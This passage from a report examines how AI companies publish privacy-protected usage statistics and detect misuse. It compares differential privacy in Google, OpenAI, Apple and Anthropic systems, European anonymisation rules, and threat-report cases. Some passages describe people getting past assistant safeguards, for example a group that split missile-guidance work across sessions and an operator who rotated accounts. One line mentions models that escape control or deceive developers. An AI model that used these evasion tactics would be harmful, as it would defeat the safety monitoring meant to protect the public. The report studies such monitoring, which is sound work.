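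The weakest part is the hardware. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet prevent side-channel leaks, in which an attacker learns something from the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) reports that researchers regularly find such weaknesses in sealed hardware, and Gascón and Raykova expect more.

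A newer Google system doesn't rely on the hardware alone. Phones encrypt their numbers so that servers can add them without decrypting them, and only the noisy total becomes readable. Google plans to use it to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content. But servers that can only add encrypted numbers can't run a language model over a transcript, so the phone would have to sort the transcripts itself with a smaller, less capable model.

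### One upload or one user

Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee for Recorder's topic chart as "user-level ε = 1", and Tandon uses the same term. But Cheu and colleagues, who describe the same system, say it treats each upload as a separate protected unit.

The two descriptions agree if each user sends only one upload for the period a report covers. Suppose Anna's phone bundles a week of transcripts into one upload and the report covers that week. Removing the upload removes everything she contributed, so her guarantee is ε = 1. If the phone sends each transcript separately and she records five meetings, her guarantee weakens to ε = 5. A second phone would add a second upload.

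Cheu and colleagues describe a version in which the checks on the server establish protection for one upload. They say that anyone who wants to protect everything a user did in a week has to plan the upload schedule carefully, because that protection also depends on when the phones send data. They intend to add an encrypted user ID and a time to the data, so that the sealed programs can combine each user's uploads before adding noise.

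Even with one upload a week, Anna's total would reach ε = 52 over a year, because the reuse limit applies to each upload and doesn't limit how many she makes.

Recordings also include people who don't use the app. If five colleagues record the same meeting and their phones upload the recordings, anyone who spoke there appears in five uploads and has a guarantee of ε = 5.

### OpenAI Signals

For its 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI combined usage data with employment data and reported the combined results only for groups of at least 100 users. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* also mentions this rule.

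In February 2026 OpenAI turned the study into a regular publication called Signals and added differential privacy. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026, excluding business accounts and the coding tool Codex. It shows, for example, how topics vary with age and which countries use ChatGPT most per person.

In the data dictionary for version 1.0, OpenAI gives ε = 2 and δ = 1/N, where N is the number of messages sent in the period. The protected unit is a single message. OpenAI also explains how it sets the noise, in enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculation.

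Each month's figures come from a sample of 100,000 messages. One message can count in up to 21 sets of statistics, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each. If we treat all the counts as one long list, the most that one message can move the list is

Δ = √(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87

OpenAI then takes credit for sampling. It uses the sampling formula from earlier in reverse, to find how weak the guarantee within the sample can be while still giving ε = 2 for the whole population. If s is the share of messages in the sample, the answer is

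ε′ = ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/s)  and  δ′ = δ/s

At 2.5 billion messages a day, the sample contains about one message in 750,000, so ε′ is about 15.4. The exact formula for Gaussian noise then gives a required standard deviation of about 2.4 messages. If the calculation didn't account for the privacy gained from sampling, the required standard deviation would be about 22.

Noise of 2.4 messages hardly affects the global figures because it is much smaller than the rounding step and the sampling error. OpenAI rounds shares to three decimal places, so in a sample of 100,000 messages each step is 100 messages. The sampling error on a share of 42% is about 156 messages.

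Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the small size of the sample. An observer who knew every other message in the sample could tell about 92% of the time, from the noisy counts before rounding, whether one more message was included. But any given message has only a one in 750,000 chance of being sampled.

The choice of protected unit matters less here than it did for Recorder. If Anna sends 40 messages about her illness in a month, the rule for groups gives her a guarantee of only ε = 80. On that basis, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* overstates the protection when it says that the noise hides "any single individual (or small group)". Anna is still well protected, but by the sampling rather than the noise, because the chance that any of her 40 messages is in the sample is about 1 in 19,000.

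Damien Desfontaines keeps a list of deployed systems on his blog, Ted is writing things. The list includes Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which reports how people travel. That system uses the same ε as Signals, but it protects everything a user did in a week.

Signals also covers the same months repeatedly. Version 1.0 included figures for January 2025, and the October 2026 update still covers that month. If OpenAI draws new noise for old months, each update adds to the privacy loss, but reusing the old noisy figures does not.

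OpenAI (2026) says it publishes figures only for groups that are large enough. It puts rare work activities under "Other" and leaves out countries with too little data. If it makes these decisions from the exact counts, the guarantee doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover the cap that could reveal Alice's secret. Making them from the noisy counts would avoid the problem.

A report this coarse can't show rare dangers. Its main topics include writing, technical help and practical guidance, and none of them concerns misuse. A misuse topic would still round to zero if it made up less than 0.05% of all messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that could be as many as 37 million messages a month.

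Microsoft's *Copilot Usage Report 2025* drew on 37.5 million conversations. For privacy, it relied on removing identifying details and on automated summaries, without a differential privacy guarantee.

### Apple's noise on the device

Apple's devices add noise to each answer before sending it, so the company never holds the true answers. Apple announced the approach in 2016 but at first didn't publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reverse-engineered the software to find it. Each item a device sent had ε = 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of 16 a day across four features. This limit reset every day, so the total could reach 480 in a month.

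Apple has since published ε values for several features. For emoji statistics, it gives ε = 4 and a limit of one contribution a day. This promise is much clearer than the 2016 one, but the daily values still add up to ε = 1,460 over a year.

In April 2025 Apple explained how it would apply differential privacy to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. To learn which images people ask its Genmoji feature to draw, Apple asks devices whether they have seen a certain phrase, and the devices sometimes answer at random. For longer text, Apple writes artificial emails and sends devices vectors that represent them. Each device compares these vectors with a few of its owner's recent emails, then reports which artificial email is closest, with noise added. Only users who share device analytics take part.

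Apple can learn only about phrases and messages already on its list. Apple said hundreds of people would have to use a term before the company could discover it, so a term used by only 20 people would stay hidden.

### Anthropic Insights

Because the tool writes rich descriptions, Tamkin and colleagues used several imperfect safeguards, such as minimum cluster sizes, instead of differential privacy. They counted a description as private if it could identify even a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15. In a test on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

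The three outside groups that used the tool in 2026 were a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and only from users who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

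The researchers wrote their own questions and tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Anthropic then ran the questions on its own data, and its staff read every cluster description before sharing it. The staff edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study for privacy, safety or quality reasons, but kept most clusters about misuse.

This method can answer questions that counts of broad topics can't. For example, the Stanford group asked what kinds of work people delegate to Claude. Anthropic reports that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo.

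Anthropic argues that exposing users can do serious harm, but that sharing nothing would leave the world blind to a major technological change. It considers its protections strong and effective. In its view, a finding that some Claude users are job hunting harms nobody, because it is true of millions of people and identifies none of them. The company aims to prevent four outcomes:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude
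- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about the members of a small, recognizable group
- exposing an organisation's secrets

Whether Anthropic considers a group small enough to be exposed depends on the subject. The company is much less concerned about narrowing a cluster down to 20 people who like swimming than to 20 people who want to leave their partners.

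Anthropic aims to prevent some harms that differential privacy allows. For example, it would treat a noisy count as a disclosure if the count revealed what a whole sect had asked about. However, its approach depends on somebody recognizing the group and knowing what is sensitive, while a differentially private system protects people even when nobody thought to look for their secrets.

Subtraction can still reveal some suppressed counts. Anthropic says this is also true of its earlier public data. Adding noise to every count would prevent readers from calculating the suppressed counts exactly.

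The company also merges clusters that are too small to publish alone. A merged cluster can combine unrelated activities, so a small group seeking weapons could appear under a description that better fits the rest of the cluster.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or cause any other harm on Anthropic's list. Anthropic also gave it $1,000 in Claude credits and offered more if needed.

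The auditors identified no one, but they linked one cluster with high confidence to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases specific to that software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project and the auditors couldn't connect the cluster to any of them. Anthropic considers a similar leak about a private tool very unlikely, partly because the studies left out business customers.

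The result is good evidence that these clusters are hard to trace to individuals, but weaker evidence about the method. One team spent two weeks on one set of results, while anyone who downloads the data can work on it for years. The link to the project also shows that distinctive wording can get through every layer, including human review.

In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users, write descriptions that reuse less of the original phrasing, and test future releases with the auditors' method.

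Higher minimums will make such links harder to find, but they will also hide more rare topics. If a company samples 250,000 of the 500 million weekly conversations in our example, a cluster of 50 in the sample represents about 100,000 conversations a week. With a minimum of 500, a topic would need about a million conversations a week to be reported.

### The systems compared

| System | Protected unit | ε and δ | Period | Small counts | Who can check |
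|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Recorder (2025) | One upload, which equals one user only if each user sends one | ε = 1; δ set in the access policy | One report, with a limit on reusing uploads | Discovered topics must pass a noisy threshold | Anyone can compare the public code with the log |
| OpenAI Signals, version 1.0 (2026) | One message | ε = 2; δ = 1/N | Sampled monthly | Groups rare work activities and leaves out small populations | Outsiders can check the formula but not whether OpenAI applied it |
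| Apple emoji statistics | One contribution from a device | ε = 4; δ = 0 | One day | Noise hides rare items | Researchers who take the software apart |
| Anthropic Insights pilot (2026) | None | None | April and May 2026 | Minimum numbers of users and conversations; merges small clusters | Imperial's team checked the released clusters |

Comparing the values of ε directly would be misleading. Suppose Anna contributes one item a day for a year. Under basic composition, her total ε is 365 with Google if it uses each daily upload once, 730 with OpenAI and 1,460 with Apple. All three totals are too large to guarantee her any meaningful privacy, though OpenAI's tiny sample still protects her. Google could lower her total by having phones upload less often, and Apple by accepting fewer contributions.

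### What European regulators count as anonymous

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on how to decide whether data is anonymous (*Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, 2026). The Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), Berlin's regulator and a lead drafter, gave 30 October as the deadline for public comments.

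Under the draft, data is anonymous if there is no more than an insignificant chance that someone could identify a person in it by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance doesn't have to be zero. The draft sets out three criteria:

- No combination of details in the data belongs to just one person.
- Nobody can match the data to other information about the same person.
- Nobody can use the data to draw a specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual.

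Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails any of them, the company has to analyse it further. Anthropic says it assesses its releases against the same criteria.

*Anonymisation After SRB*, in the newsletter digidata, points out that the guidelines don't tell readers when to use differential privacy. But one of the tests the guidelines suggest for the third criterion closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. A company can check whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his own data by producing the report twice, once with his data and once without. If the conclusion follows equally well from both versions, it comes from what is generally true of people like him, and the report passes the test for that conclusion.

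The draft test depends on whether the two versions would lead to significantly different beliefs that somebody might act on, and it doesn't use ε. A company with ε = 1 could argue that a suspicion of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) can rise to no more than 0.27%, which would rarely change what anyone does. It couldn't make that argument at ε = 13, because the same suspicion could rise to 99.8%.

The test also removes everything about John Smith, not just one message, so a guarantee for single messages or uploads doesn't establish that a report would pass. To establish this, Google would have to show that each user sends only one upload, and OpenAI would have to rely on its sampling.

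The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, so a low average risk isn't enough. If one cluster among thousands exposes someone, the whole release counts as containing personal data unless the company handles that cluster separately.

The draft makes an exception for attackers who can't tell which of their inferences are right. In one example, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation but gets only one right with much confidence, and can't tell which. The EDPB doesn't count this as a violation. The exception wouldn't cover the *CLIOPATRA* attack, because the attacker knew which answers to trust.

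The draft may be stricter than differential privacy about small groups. Suppose a manager learns that everyone on the team answered a company culture survey and nobody gave a score above 3 out of 5. The EDPB says this result relates to each member individually, even though it contains only totals.

The case is harder if Anna belongs to a sect of 20 people who do everything together. The police would reach nearly the same conclusion about her whether or not the report included her data, which suggests that her data disclosed nothing. But the draft accepts such conclusions only when they come from general knowledge or a large population, and 20 people are not a large population. A company therefore couldn't safely assume that its guarantee rules out disclosure under the draft.

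Regulators may also consider a wider range of attackers than Anthropic does. The EDPB's list includes partners, friends and colleagues, who may know things about a person that aren't public. Anthropic assumes an outsider who uses only what a member of the public could reasonably obtain. A former husband who knows when Anna fell ill and how she describes her symptoms could learn more about her from a report than that outsider could.

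The EDPB also warns companies not to rely on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to assess and can change. Companies may weigh the value of identifying someone against the effort it takes, and Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it says that planting conversations isn't worth the effort. But the board expects AI agents to make attacks easier, and recommends that companies periodically reassess the risk. If a company then finds the risk too high, it can withdraw its dataset but not the copies that others have downloaded.

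## Cases: how rare dangerous use is found and reported

AI companies have described many cases of dangerous use they found on their own services, and these cases show what a usage report could have detected. A report's totals can reveal abuse that involves many accounts, but almost never abuse by one person.

### Abuse spread over many accounts

In September 2024, Clio grouped a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators then found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and the company removed them.

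Tamkin and colleagues describe two similar discoveries. Many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play, and Anthropic closed them because they were coordinated. Several other accounts had heavy suspicious traffic because they were reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed the formats some of these operations used, but Clio found them because it groups conversations by meaning.

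A differentially private report could have shown the keyword cluster if enough accounts took part. Its readers would probably have seen nothing wrong, because asking for search keywords is an ordinary task. Investigators had to look at the accounts behind the cluster to recognize the abuse. The resellers would have been even harder to spot, because the contribution bound would hide the heavy traffic that made their accounts stand out.

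Anthropic found these cases in safety runs, without the minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check that it applies to research. When a cluster looked suspicious, designated staff could read flagged conversations in a secure environment. Safety runs also cover some traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, which the published research left out. Anthropic took no automatic action on clusters alone, since innocent users can end up in a suspicious one. The cases are good evidence that clustering can find coordinated abuse, but they don't show whether a report with full privacy protection would find it.

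Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and then ran Clio on only those. Most of the clusters were harmless. Anthropic reviewed a few more closely and closed accounts as a result, mostly for producing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

Filtering by topic first could also help a private report, because a rare subject is less likely to be absorbed into a broad cluster. The filter doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if it classifies each conversation separately. But a discovered cluster would still need enough users to pass the threshold.

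### Finding mistakes in the classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. A model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

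The disagreements pointed to both missed cases and false alarms. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it. In a cluster of role-play with sensitive themes and no limits, they flagged only 31% of conversations. They wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programmers' questions about security, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

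Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's scores as correct, so this method can't find mistakes that the model and the classifiers share.

A company could make the same comparison under differential privacy, because the comparison requires only an average score and a flag rate for each cluster. In a cluster of 10,000 users, noise of scale 1 on the number flagged would typically change the rate by about 0.01 percentage points. But if the classifiers missed all 20 users who want a biological weapon, the flag rate of any large cluster would not change noticeably. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a harmful pattern is absent.

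### Harm done by one or a few accounts

Companies describe individual cases in threat reports, which cover accounts they have investigated and closed. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they aren't typical of misuse.

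Nine of these cases are influence operations, which try to manipulate public opinion while hiding who is behind them. In five of the nine, Anthropic removed a single Claude account. Two cases began with an outside tip, and the company found the other seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It doesn't say whether Anthropic Insights helped find any of the nine.

The table compares some of the report's cases with what a differentially private report could have shown about them. It assumes that every account was active in the period, that each counts once, and that all the relevant conversations get the same label. Both private reports have ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6. For the weekly reports, these are totals for a whole year.

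| Operation | Claude accounts | How Anthropic found it | Single private report | Weekly private reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | 1 | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Hidden | Hidden |
| Fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Hidden | Hidden |
| Software for a Russian attack-drone swarm | 9, of which 8 did only ordinary work | Internal weapons investigation | Hidden | Hidden |
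| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | 29, all run by one person | Internal investigation | Shown | Hidden |
| Copying Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models | More than 3,500 | Detection of fraudulent account networks and of attempts to extract reasoning | Shown | Shown |

One account can do a lot of harm. The user in the Central African Republic wrote pro-Russian and anti-French stories for a station that broadcast them daily, and also forged government documents. Even under the best possible rule, at most one report in a million would name a cluster containing only this account.

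A fixed category would hardly help. With 1,000 categories and ε = 1 for each week, a single account would set off the alarm about once every 19,000 weeks, compared with once every 52,000 weeks for an empty category.

A label can also fail to show what an operation is for. The Bangladeshi operator's software produced fabricated headlines in batches of 15, and a usage report might put them in a cluster about writing Bengali news. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. A system that summarizes one conversation at a time could record much of this work as ordinary programming. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

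These cases also show that accounts correspond poorly to people. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid detection, but a private report that protects accounts would count the operator as 29 users, making the operation easier to see. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller shared one account, and the report would count them as one user. A French-speaking hacker used access keys stolen from other customers to run attacks for a month, so a report would attribute the attacks to the keys' owners.

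### Biology and the limits of a count

Anthropic's biology cases come closest to the running example of 20 users who want a biological weapon. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation that followed uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. In another case, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. A report that counts each user once would give that researcher the same weight as someone who asked a single question.

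Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped someone make a weapon. A differentially private count of these efforts could have been accurate, but readers couldn't have told from it how many were dangerous. Investigators who had access to the conversations also had trouble telling, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its published cases meant harm.

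The content of one account can also reveal a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The model refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user also had it edit status reports on similar work. OpenAI learned from these reports about an effort that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A usage report would probably have counted this user among the many people who edit documents.

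### Small shares that include very many people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

Differential privacy would barely change these figures. Even if 52 weekly reports shared a yearly ε of 1, the added noise would create a margin of error of 156 users, about 0.01% of 1.2 million.

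Classifier errors could change these estimates greatly. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would add about 800,000 people, more than OpenAI's whole estimate for psychosis and mania. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can significantly change the results. Having clinicians check a sample of the classifier's decisions would improve the estimates' accuracy far more than raising ε would.

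A figure like this is useful even though it identifies nobody. If more than a million people a week may be discussing suicide with an assistant, the company has good reason to improve how the assistant responds to everyone. But to get help to one person in immediate danger, the company has to look at that person's conversation.

### What companies withhold for safety

Publishing a cluster can be dangerous even when it is safe for users' privacy. Suppose 100,000 people use the same trick to get past an assistant's safeguards. Describing the trick would reveal almost nothing about any one of them, but it would teach readers how to use it.

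Anthropic withheld misuse clusters from its 2026 pilot if they described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. It also passed the aggregated data on misuse to its own Safeguards team.

The clusters that Anthropic edited or removed were larger than average. In the Stanford study, for example, they made up 1.9% of the clusters but 4.28% of the conversations, according to the Anthropic appendix. These figures also include changes made for privacy or quality, so they don't show how much the company withheld for safety alone.

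Reviewers could also remove dangerous clusters from a differentially private report. This would count as post-processing as long as they looked only at text the private system had already released.

The remaining misuse clusters may make the conversations in them look worse than they are. Anthropic tells its model to describe harmful behaviour clearly and slightly prefers descriptions that do. This helps the tool detect real harm, but it can also lead to ordinary legal guidance being labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Asking the model to find a problem in every conversation makes this worse, because it will report one even where there is none. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the clusters to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

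Threat reports also omit details. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld technical details and the names of institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm.

### Investigating individual accounts

Threat reports come out of a separate process that deals with named accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources for its cases. Investigators read the activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts. OpenAI works in a similar way. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank.

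A company can find a dangerous account and still make the wrong decision about it. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in Canada. OpenAI's automated system had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that human reviewers had examined the account and that the company had banned it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI didn't tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. The broadcaster DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for that decision.

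O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI found the killer's second account only after the name became public. A differentially private usage report couldn't have identified this person. The failure came after OpenAI's automated system had already flagged the first account.

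### Incident reports required by law

California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to tell the state about the most serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

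These laws cover much less than a safety team would investigate. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, defined by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. It also includes certain cases in which someone steals a model, or a model escapes control or deceives its developer. If the 20 users asked for help with a biological weapon and the assistant refused, the company probably wouldn't have to report them. The Tumbler Ridge case probably wouldn't meet the definition either.

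The public sees little of what companies do report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information. With only two or three incidents in a year, the summary may either contain little detail or make it easy to guess which companies were involved.

### Can outsiders check the investigations?

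A good reason to keep public statistics separate from investigations of named users is that a noisy statistic can still be useful, but an investigator has to know exactly which account to close.

The worry is that the public has to trust AI companies about everything they find in private. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account only after the attack. They don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and left unreported, or how many of those would have justified a report. Anthropic has a commercial interest in its claims about Alibaba and other Chinese developers, because they are its competitors.

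Outsiders can check some of what companies publish. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African operation, and Anthropic publishes web domains and other traces that researchers can look up. But outsiders can check only the cases a company chooses to disclose, and they can't tell from these how many accounts the company missed or wrongly closed.

More figures about the investigations would help. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for that number, so OpenAI could be referring nearly everyone who seems dangerous or only a small fraction of them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be much more useful if it also showed how many accounts the automated system flagged and what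 human reviewers decided about them.

OpenAI could publish those figures with differential privacy. Suppose it counts each account once a quarter, under the final outcome of its review, such as cleared, banned or referred to the police. With ε = 1 for the whole year, each quarterly count would have noise of scale 4 and a 95% margin of error of ±12. A count of 200 referrals would still be accurate enough to show a large change in policy.

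The same noise would hide the smallest numbers. OpenAI published exact figures for the second half of 2025, when it received 10 emergency requests for user data from law enforcement or government agencies and disclosed data about one account. In the first half of 2026 it received 28 such requests, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. A reader who wants to know whether the company ever hands over data in an emergency needs to tell one from zero. But exact figures can also reveal the outcome of individual requests. If OpenAI had reported no disclosures for 2025, anyone who knew of a particular emergency request that year could have concluded that it had failed.

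Even exact totals can't show whether OpenAI made a reasonable decision about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. To judge that, someone independent of the company would have to read the conversations and the reviewers' notes. An auditor or regulator could do this in confidence and publish only how often they disagreed with the company's decisions.
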